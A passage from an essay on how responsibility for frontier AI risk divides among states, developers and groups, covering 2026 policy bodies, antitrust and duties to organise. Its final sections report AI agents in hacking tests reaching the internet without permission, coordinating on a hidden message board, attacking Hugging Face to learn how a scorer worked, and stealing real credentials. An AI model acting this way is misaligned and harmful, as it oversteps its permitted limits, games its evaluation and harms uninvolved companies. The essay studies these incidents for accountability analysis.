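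By then the force had tried to assign one duty through its 9 October disclosure demand, first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement called notification and repair a critical national security duty, not an option, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24. But the force probably couldn't have created penalties for companies that ignored the demand. De Mooy explains that even an executive order can't impose new penalties unless it relies on powers that Congress has already granted.

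Clayton seems to recognise the problem. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. The task force was by then considering mandatory reporting, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, was to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks. But the task force needs laws to enforce, and Congress had passed none that specifically required frontier developers to report such incidents.

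The Justice Department can enforce existing laws. It set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that coordinates criminal and civil cases, keeps prosecutors from interfering with each other's work, recommends priorities and writes guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an investigation or bringing charges, although the memo doesn't appear to require the task force's approval.

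Prosecution usually comes after the harm, and carelessness alone is often not a crime, though the fear of prosecution may still make companies more careful. But the new body has also absorbed a task force that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws. With Congress inactive, states such as California have assigned most of the duties in the United States. The federal officials who coordinate cases against companies may now also go to court to overturn those state laws.

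### What the new Congress may change

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats, a united Democratic party would need four Republicans to join it. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on Wiblin's forecast Democrats would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

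Wiblin thinks a strong AI law is therefore unlikely without another shocking incident, but he sees four ways for Congress to act. It could pass measures that both parties already like, possibly including whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting to Congress. It could add AI provisions to bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could question or reject nominees for AI-related posts, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. Neither of the last two needs the president's signature. Hearings would also create a forum in Bovens's sense, where executives and officials have to explain themselves.

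If the state must carry or assign the duty, the most useful addition would be money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give CAISI a larger role. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that CAISI would license independent auditors and frontier developers would have to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks, not just whether it had followed its own plan. The draft didn't require companies to act on the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan said the version she planned to introduce would.

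### How Europe and Britain have assigned the work

The EU has assigned the task more clearly. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on model providers. It can demand information from providers, test their models itself, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The office leaves prevention to the providers and checks on them, in line with Goodin's model. It doesn't approve models before release.

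The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, does more of the testing itself. It has a large technical staff and tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

| Body | Main task | Can it compel developers? | Position in December 2026 |
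|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Test cyber abilities before release | No | Due in August; White House chose to keep it secret |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate policy and recommend what government should do | Not by itself | Report due in February 2027 |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinate enforcement of existing law | Through the courts, if a law applies | Announced in November |
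| EU AI Office | Enforce model providers' duties | Yes | Able to fine since August |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and study safeguards | No | Testing by agreement |

The EU comes closest to what Shue and Goodin had in mind, because a known body has a defined task and the authority to perform it. That body's enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026, so there was little evidence yet of how well it would use them. Britain's institute shows that a state can learn a great deal without compelling developers to cooperate, but a developer that refused would break no law.

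### Whether the state knows enough

A state can't supervise work it doesn't understand. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best information about using AI to automate AI research stays inside companies, which could leave the government unprepared if progress suddenly accelerated.

Access to a model doesn't fully solve this. The British institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and, according to Zvi, found a substantial gap between that version's abilities and those it measured later. A careful test of the wrong version can therefore give false reassurance. Fortune reports that American officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and they may have had this problem in mind.

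Staffing matters even more if testing becomes compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can test four models at a time. If developers submit six in the same week, two could legally reach the public untested. The institute also points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the definition of which incidents companies must report was still not settled.

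Defenders of the state's role can reply that the state needn't know as much as the developer. It can make the developer explain its tests, hire outside experts to check the explanation, and demand more if the explanation is poor. On some questions the state knows more than any company. OpenAI concedes that the federal government has unique capabilities, including access to classified intelligence. After the 3 December meeting with the accord's signatories, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to Reuters. The government is well placed to judge that because it employs codebreakers, although outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

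### Capture by industry

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Secrecy makes this easier. The testing framework seems particularly vulnerable to capture, since Fortune reports concern that a few dominant firms are shaping American rules in private conversations. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

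In a 9 September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups warned of capture and argued that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards and structure. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, so this worry extends beyond people who want more regulation.

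An agency that must both promote and police an industry can be captured without secrecy or bribery, because it may prefer to promote it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton promising to do both for AI, as the government once did for aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration long had a legal mandate to encourage air travel as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional part in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people and critics blamed the double mandate for lax oversight. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar double mandate, because Trump told it to keep America in the lead and it is chartered to address threats without overregulating.

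### The libertarian reply

Libertarians doubt that giving the state more control would make people safer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the companies' voluntary accord with the White House. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but complains that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One obvious question is what role the government itself will play. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing Trump released when he launched the force gave it a part in enforcing the accord. Clayton and the national cyber director later took charge of a working group on the accord, but the group may not be able to make the companies keep to it.

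Libertarians should worry as much about an undefined state role as a large one, because officials can expand an undefined role as they please. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models affected every customer that relied on them. De Mooy objects that it followed no published criteria and left no defined path for restoring service. She also reports that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, again without published criteria. Officials with that much discretion could reward a friendly company or punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

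The state may also want the dangerous abilities for itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, conducts its own cyber operations, so it has some reason to value a model's hacking skills as well as to fear them. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

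These objections are strong against secret discretion but much weaker against assigning duties by law. Even Cato's preferred alternative depends on the state, since a company that breaks its promises and injures someone will be held liable, if at all, in a public court. De Mooy, who accepts that review before release is reasonable, would limit officials with published thresholds, written reasons, a right of appeal and a maximum review period. If that period ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to restrict it.

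That last safeguard protects companies from endless delay, but it carries the same risk as the deadline in the CAISI proposal, because an understaffed agency would let models through by default. If release were blocked until the agency finished, officials could hold up a harmless model by doing nothing. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, waiting seems safer, provided the agency must give reasons that a court can review. For most other models, release by default is easier to defend. Neither rule deals with a government that wants to use the models it tests. Britain has partly addressed this problem by putting its testers in a science department, while the United States has given the key decision to the head of an intelligence agency.

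## The view that everyone who contributes shares a duty to organise

In December 2026, no American official had the job of deciding how fast frontier AI should develop. No single developer could set the pace either, since a company that slowed down alone would probably just fall behind its rivals. Some philosophers think that when an important task is nobody's job and nobody can do it alone, everyone who contributes to the problem has a duty to help organise a group that can do it.

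### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used sweatshops to defend a view of this kind. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt didn't set the wages in the factory that made it. The retailer pays its suppliers little because its competitors do, and the factory's owner fears losing the order if he raises wages. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young traced injustices like these low wages to structural processes, in which many people pursue their own aims, mostly within accepted rules. On her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares responsibility for making it less unjust.

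Young wanted to keep liability, so a court should still punish the factory's owner if he locks the fire exits. But the next owner will face the same pressure to cut costs, and only collective action can change that pressure. In *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), Maeve McKeown explains that Young meant a political responsibility, not a moral or legal one, because shoppers do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* argues that individuals must take part in global civil society, which could mean joining a union or a consumer campaign.

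Young wrote about injustice, not dangerous technology, but AI developers put one another under similar pressure. Each has ordinary commercial reasons to release its next model quickly, and together they create a risk for people who had no say in it. (An executive who hides a failed safety test is more like the owner who locks the fire exits.)

People don't all owe the same amount on this model. Young suggested four measures:

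- Power, or how much a person can influence the process. A chief executive who can postpone a release owes more than a subscriber who can only cancel.
- Privilege, or how much she gains from the process. An engineer with valuable shares can also afford to risk more than a contractor who labels training data.
- Interest, or how much she would gain from changing it. Young counted sweatshop workers among those responsible, because they have the most at stake. A hospital that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks has a similar reason to press for change.
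- Collective ability, or whether she already belongs to a group that can act. A laboratory's employees can organise more easily than its users, who mostly don't know one another.

These measures help show who should do the most, but not how much is enough. They can also conflict, because developers have the most power over the pace of AI, while the people with the strongest interest in slowing it may have almost none.

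### Miller's six connections

The political philosopher David Miller wanted a way to identify who has the responsibility to put a particular bad situation right, which he called remedial responsibility. The philosopher Thom Brooks quotes Miller as saying that we should always look for someone because it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when people could relieve it.

Miller thought that six kinds of connection could give a party this responsibility. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, defines each of them briefly. Suppose that, after the theft in the invoice case, other banks still use the same model and don't know about its flaw. The connections then fall roughly like this:

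| Connection | What it means | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributed to the situation | Developer, cloud company |
| Outcome responsibility | The situation counts as its doing, even if it isn't to blame | Developer |
| Moral responsibility | Is to blame for the situation | Developer |
| Capacity | Is especially able to put it right | Developer, cloud company |
| Benefit | Gains from the situation | Developer, cloud company |
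| Community | Has a special relationship with those affected | The bank that lost money, if it shares an association with the others |

The developer has five of the six connections, so it should warn the banks and fix the model. If it has gone bankrupt, the cloud company is the next best candidate, because it can cut off the model. Miller was writing about suffering that already exists, but a known flaw that endangers people also seems bad enough to need a remedy.

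The theory is less clear when the connections point to different parties. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller, reads him as giving all six connections equal weight. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that a state could then cause suffering in another state, deserve the blame for it, and still not have to remedy it. Similarly, a careless developer might leave the repairs to a richer rival. One answer is that whoever can stop the harm fastest should do so, then recover the cost from whoever was at fault.

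Miller's account works well for a task that one party can do, such as warning the banks. It helps less with the pace of AI development, which no single developer controls, however closely connected it is to the problem. Young's model suits that problem better, but it depends on people forming a group that can act.

### Which groups can have duties

People say that OpenAI ought to delay a model and that the AI industry ought to be more careful. OpenAI has a board that can consider the reasons and make a decision, while the industry has nothing similar. Many philosophers think this means that OpenAI can have a duty but the industry cannot.

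In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, because their judgements can differ from those of their members. Suppose a board of three agrees to delay a model if its capability is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and otherwise to release it. The members then vote:

| Board member | Is the capability dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we delay? |
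|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Most members think the capability is dangerous and most think the safeguards are inadequate, so under the board's rule it should delay. But most vote against delay, B because she trusts the safeguards and C because he thinks the capability is harmless.

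The board could vote only on the first two questions and then apply its rule, but it would then delay the model even though two of its three members oppose that. If it voted only on delay, it would release the model without agreed reasons for doing so. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that gives members equal weight and treats every question alike can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of votes.

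A board that wants to be consistent therefore has to form a judgement of its own, rather than just report what most of its members think about each question. List and Pettit think such a group can be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

This also helps explain how a company can do wrong when none of its directors has. If the board in the example above releases the model and people get hurt, B and C can each defend their own vote, but the board as a whole had found a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards. This resembles the problem of many hands as van de Poel defines it, although the directors should have noticed the contradiction if they saw all the votes.

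Stephanie Collins's *Group Duties* (2019) divides groups into three types. A "collective", such as OpenAI, has a procedure for deciding as a group. Members of a "coalition", such as a loose protest movement, share a goal, believe that the others share it and are willing to work together, but they have no such procedure. Any other set of people, such as everyone who used ChatGPT yesterday, is a "combination". Collins argues that only collectives can have duties, because only they can consider reasons and act on them as a group.

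When a group can't hold duties itself, Collins places duties on its individual members. Suppose several strangers on a beach see someone drowning and can launch the rescue boat only together. They have no duty as a group because they aren't yet a collective, but each has a duty to organise, which Collins calls a collectivization duty in a 2013 paper. Each must take reasonable steps towards forming a group that can launch the boat, and must respond to what the others do. One might call for help, and another might take an oar when she hears the call.

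Bill Wringe thinks unorganised groups can have duties too. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he distinguishes the group that has an obligation from the people who must act on it. Humanity could have an obligation even though it can't deliberate, because the obligation is addressed to individual people, who can. He thinks such obligations explain why individuals have duties. On this view, each stranger should help with the boat because together they ought to save the swimmer.

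Anne Schwenkenbecher agrees that unorganised people, such as the strangers on the beach, can hold a duty jointly, but only if they can act together. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), she argues against Wringe that humanity as a whole can't hold one because it isn't capable of joint action.

A few AI laboratories whose chief executives can telephone one another would probably meet Schwenkenbecher's condition, but hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users wouldn't. All three accounts require much the same conduct from the laboratories, since each has to take steps towards acting with the others. If the laboratories never act, Wringe and Schwenkenbecher can say that together they failed to do what they ought to have done, whereas Collins can criticise only the companies that didn't try.

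### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

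The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune described their wording as careful and slightly vague. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they wanted mechanisms for future coordination, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories also described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each party does better still by not cooperating while the others do.

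In Collins's terms, the signatories were roughly a coalition. They shared a goal and could see one another's names, but they had no way to decide anything as a group. Their letter was a step towards creating a body that could make such decisions. Signing it may have been all that a junior engineer owed. By Young's measure of power, Amodei owed more, because he could change what Anthropic did.

### Amodei's three steps

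On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he didn't propose that they stop training them. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer.

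He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

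The promise about evaluators is an example of what a duty to organise can require. A company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but it needs to know whether they have. Anthropic can let evaluators in before anyone has agreed to slow down, which makes its conduct easier to check and gives others more reason to cooperate. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that laboratories have so far let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

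By November, Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He opposed using such a law to weaken tort liability. A law would bind companies that refused to cooperate and avoid much of the legal trouble that a private agreement could cause.

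### The antitrust objection

American law may forbid the agreement Amodei wants companies to make. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement not to develop or release products.

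Safety might not be a defence even if a court weighed the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the defence concerns catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers could hardly count on that when the penalty is three times the damages.

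He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, high if they sign a binding agreement, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. But the features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

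The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, but argue that a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money. As evidence, they cite rival executives' public support for Amodei and the July statement by laboratory employees. The claim may be hard to prove, since Amodei's only firm commitment was one Anthropic made alone, but the suit shows that even signing a letter can carry some legal risk.

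Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said combining regulation with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

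Part of this disagreement comes from treating information sharing and agreements to slow down as the same activity. Companies can probably warn each other about threats, since a 2014 government statement says that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law. But according to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would likewise protect information sharing about cyber and biological threats and loss of control, but neither the bill nor the statement clearly protects a promise to slow down. The broader federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors don't help either. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

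Antitrust experts also disagree about how courts would treat a slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are therefore lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

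Antitrust law can also protect safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1bn after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could similarly misuse a joint safety standard by agreeing not to exceed it.

The legally safest way for laboratories to coordinate is through the government. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition, and Felstead notes that companies obeying a statutory order to stop wouldn't be conspiring. Antitrust law therefore limits how laboratories can organise, but they can still share warnings, give evaluators access, set their own limits and lobby together for a law that binds them all.

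### Whether a duty on everyone binds anyone

A common objection is that if everyone has a duty, nobody in particular has it. Each laboratory can wait for the others, and if none of them acts, it is hard to say which one did wrong. (Whether people actually do less when they share a duty is a separate, empirical question.)

A duty to organise requires each party to take only the steps it can. The objection would be strong against a duty to slow the whole industry, since no single company can do that. A laboratory breaches the duty to organise if, for example, it refuses to discuss common standards or keeps out evaluators who could show its rivals that it is being careful. A laboratory that does what it can has met its duty even if the others refuse to join. A subscriber with no influence over any laboratory may owe very little.

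Young weakened her own answer to this objection because she resisted blaming people who don't do their part. Martha Nussbaum criticised her for this in the foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Nussbaum argued that someone who has a responsibility and does nothing about it for years is eventually at fault. Nussbaum seems right, and her point applies more strongly to a company than to a shopper, because the company has staff who can work out what it should do.

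Such a duty remains hard to enforce because, before the group exists, nobody has the authority to question those who fail to help create it. They therefore aren't accountable in Bovens's sense. This is a good reason to replace the shared duty with definite tasks as soon as possible. For example, if developers and governments set up a body to test every frontier model within 30 days, anyone can see whether it met the deadline.

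### Whether joint restraint serves the companies that propose it

Many critics think that Amodei's proposal would mainly help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares the plan to what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. The newspaper argues that Anthropic plays both parts. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

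A company's motive doesn't show whether the danger is real. Companies are also unlikely to join an agreement that lets their rivals overtake them, so any agreement probably has to give its members some protection. But that protection might disadvantage smaller companies that had no part in designing the agreement.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) offers a useful way to judge such proposals. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is credible because it is burdensome to keep and binds Anthropic itself, while the other two steps also bind its competitors. The promise's credibility also depends on who the evaluators are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1bn over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

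The form of the restraint also affects who gains from it. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's scores 80. If the rules let each improve by 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead. If they instead stop everyone at 110 until safeguards improve, the challenger can catch up while the leader waits. A limit on speed therefore protects the leader much more than a temporary ceiling does. Expensive paperwork would favour large companies under either rule, unless the rules exempted developers whose models are well below the dangerous level.

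Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A duty to organise doesn't give companies the right to write the rules. The leading laboratories have a duty to do more of the work to set up a body that can control the pace of AI development, because they have more power and gain more from the race, but they needn't have a vote on its decisions.

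## Who owed what in the AI agent breaches of 2026

In 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, AI agents broke into real companies that nobody had told them to attack. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. In a separate set of breaches, several developers had relied on the same contractor, Irregular, to build the tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It chose the models and ran the test on its own systems. It left off the safeguards it gives customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet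 and leave messages for one another.

Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. OpenAI could have seen from its earlier results that these tasks had never been solved, although it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one.

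One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and some agents declined to take part. This doesn't make the agents duty-holders on Porter and colleagues' account, but anyone monitoring the reasoning would have had warning. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning on many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time might not have done as well, since OpenAI has improved them using what it learned from the attack. Still, OpenAI could have taken this precaution without spoiling the tests, because a monitor doesn't make a model worse at hacking.

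Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff on call trace an alert to an ExploitGym test and advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and starts tightening its controls |
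| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containing the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

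At least two groups of employees had noticed a message board before the attack. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI as a company therefore had the information it needed, but the people who could keep the tests closed didn't. On Thompson's view, their ignorance is no excuse if they should have made sure staff reported such behaviour to them.

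The late-May sighting may have been the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could still use the board and reach the internet, and it later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so acting in May might have changed the model itself. Stopping the test on 27 June would have been less certain to help, because the attack came from tests that OpenAI started in July.

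OpenAI accepted fault, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In its blog post of 26 August, OpenAI writes that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which admits that somebody had a duty to act. In the technical report it published the same day, it writes only that they "could have".

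Modal, a cloud company, was quicker to assign responsibility to someone else. The agents had taken over an application that one of its customers ran and used it to help reach Hugging Face. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer as telling Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI's report gives the same account.

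Hugging Face had to protect itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. Three days later OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved. OpenAI gave notice promptly once it made the connection, but by then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That would help OpenAI against a claim of deliberate wrongdoing, but a negligence claim wouldn't require proof of malice.

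### How the five views divide the duties

Each of the five views gives somebody a duty to prevent the attack, stop it, warn those at risk and repair the harm:

| View | Prevention | Stopping | Notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer first | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Supply chain | OpenAI for the test; software makers and Hugging Face for their own products | OpenAI for the agents; Hugging Face for its own servers | OpenAI to Hugging Face and software makers; Hugging Face to its users | OpenAI compensates; each company fixes its own systems |
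| Named posts | The executive who runs the research and the one who checks it | On-call staff and whoever approved the restart | Staff who saw the warning signs, then the head of incident response | The executives in charge of research and security |
| The state | Government, by setting rules for tests and checking compliance | A regulator that can halt a test | An agency that collects warnings and passes them on | Courts, by ordering compensation |
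| Everyone who contributes | Developers and evaluators, by agreeing on standards for tests | Developers and cloud companies, by arranging to cut off runaway agents | Developers, by setting up a shared warning channel | Developers, by creating a compensation fund |

The views overlap most on OpenAI's duty to stop the test. Only OpenAI could end it, and until 20 July nobody outside the company knew that the test was the source of the attack. A regulator could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, but OpenAI would still have had to carry out the order. People who think everyone shares the duty can also accept this, because a shared duty to organise doesn't cancel a company's responsibility for its own conduct.

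They disagree more about prevention. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in a tool made by the software company JFrog. On the supply-chain view, both companies owed their users reasonable care in finding such flaws. They may well have met that duty, since OpenAI describes the main flaws as previously unknown. Once OpenAI told JFrog about one of them on 6 July, JFrog also had a duty to fix it. But neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran its test, so the flaws in their products don't reduce what OpenAI owed.

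The state's part is harder to assess because no American agency had the task of preventing this kind of accident. Even the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 might not have covered the attack, since it covers testing before release and OpenAI never intended to release the research model. A government that wants to prevent such accidents has to look at what developers do with models they don't release.

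It is also hard to tell which roles at OpenAI carried these duties. The on-call staff gave bad advice on 27 June, but the public accounts don't show whether they could have stopped the test themselves. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate systems, tell affected parties and approve a restart. If these powers were unclear in July, the executives who left them unclear had a duty to assign them, and blaming the on-call staff for the whole failure would make those staff what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

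The views would have required different kinds of notice before the attack. A duty to warn likely victims would have achieved little, because on 5 July OpenAI's security team had no obvious reason to warn Hugging Face in particular. An agency or a shared warning channel would have given OpenAI somewhere to report that its agents had compromised part of their test environment. Other developers could then have checked their own tests for breaches, and at least one of them, Anthropic, had some it had not yet found.

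### The tests that Irregular built

Irregular is an Israeli start-up founded in late 2023. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government agencies, according to CTech. In the tests at issue, a model has to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

Anthropic and Irregular divided the work on Anthropic's tests. Irregular built the simulated network and chose the name of a fictional company for the model to attack. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that its model, Claude, had no internet access, but didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Claude could actually reach the internet, and the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

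Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third model broke into another company's application but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

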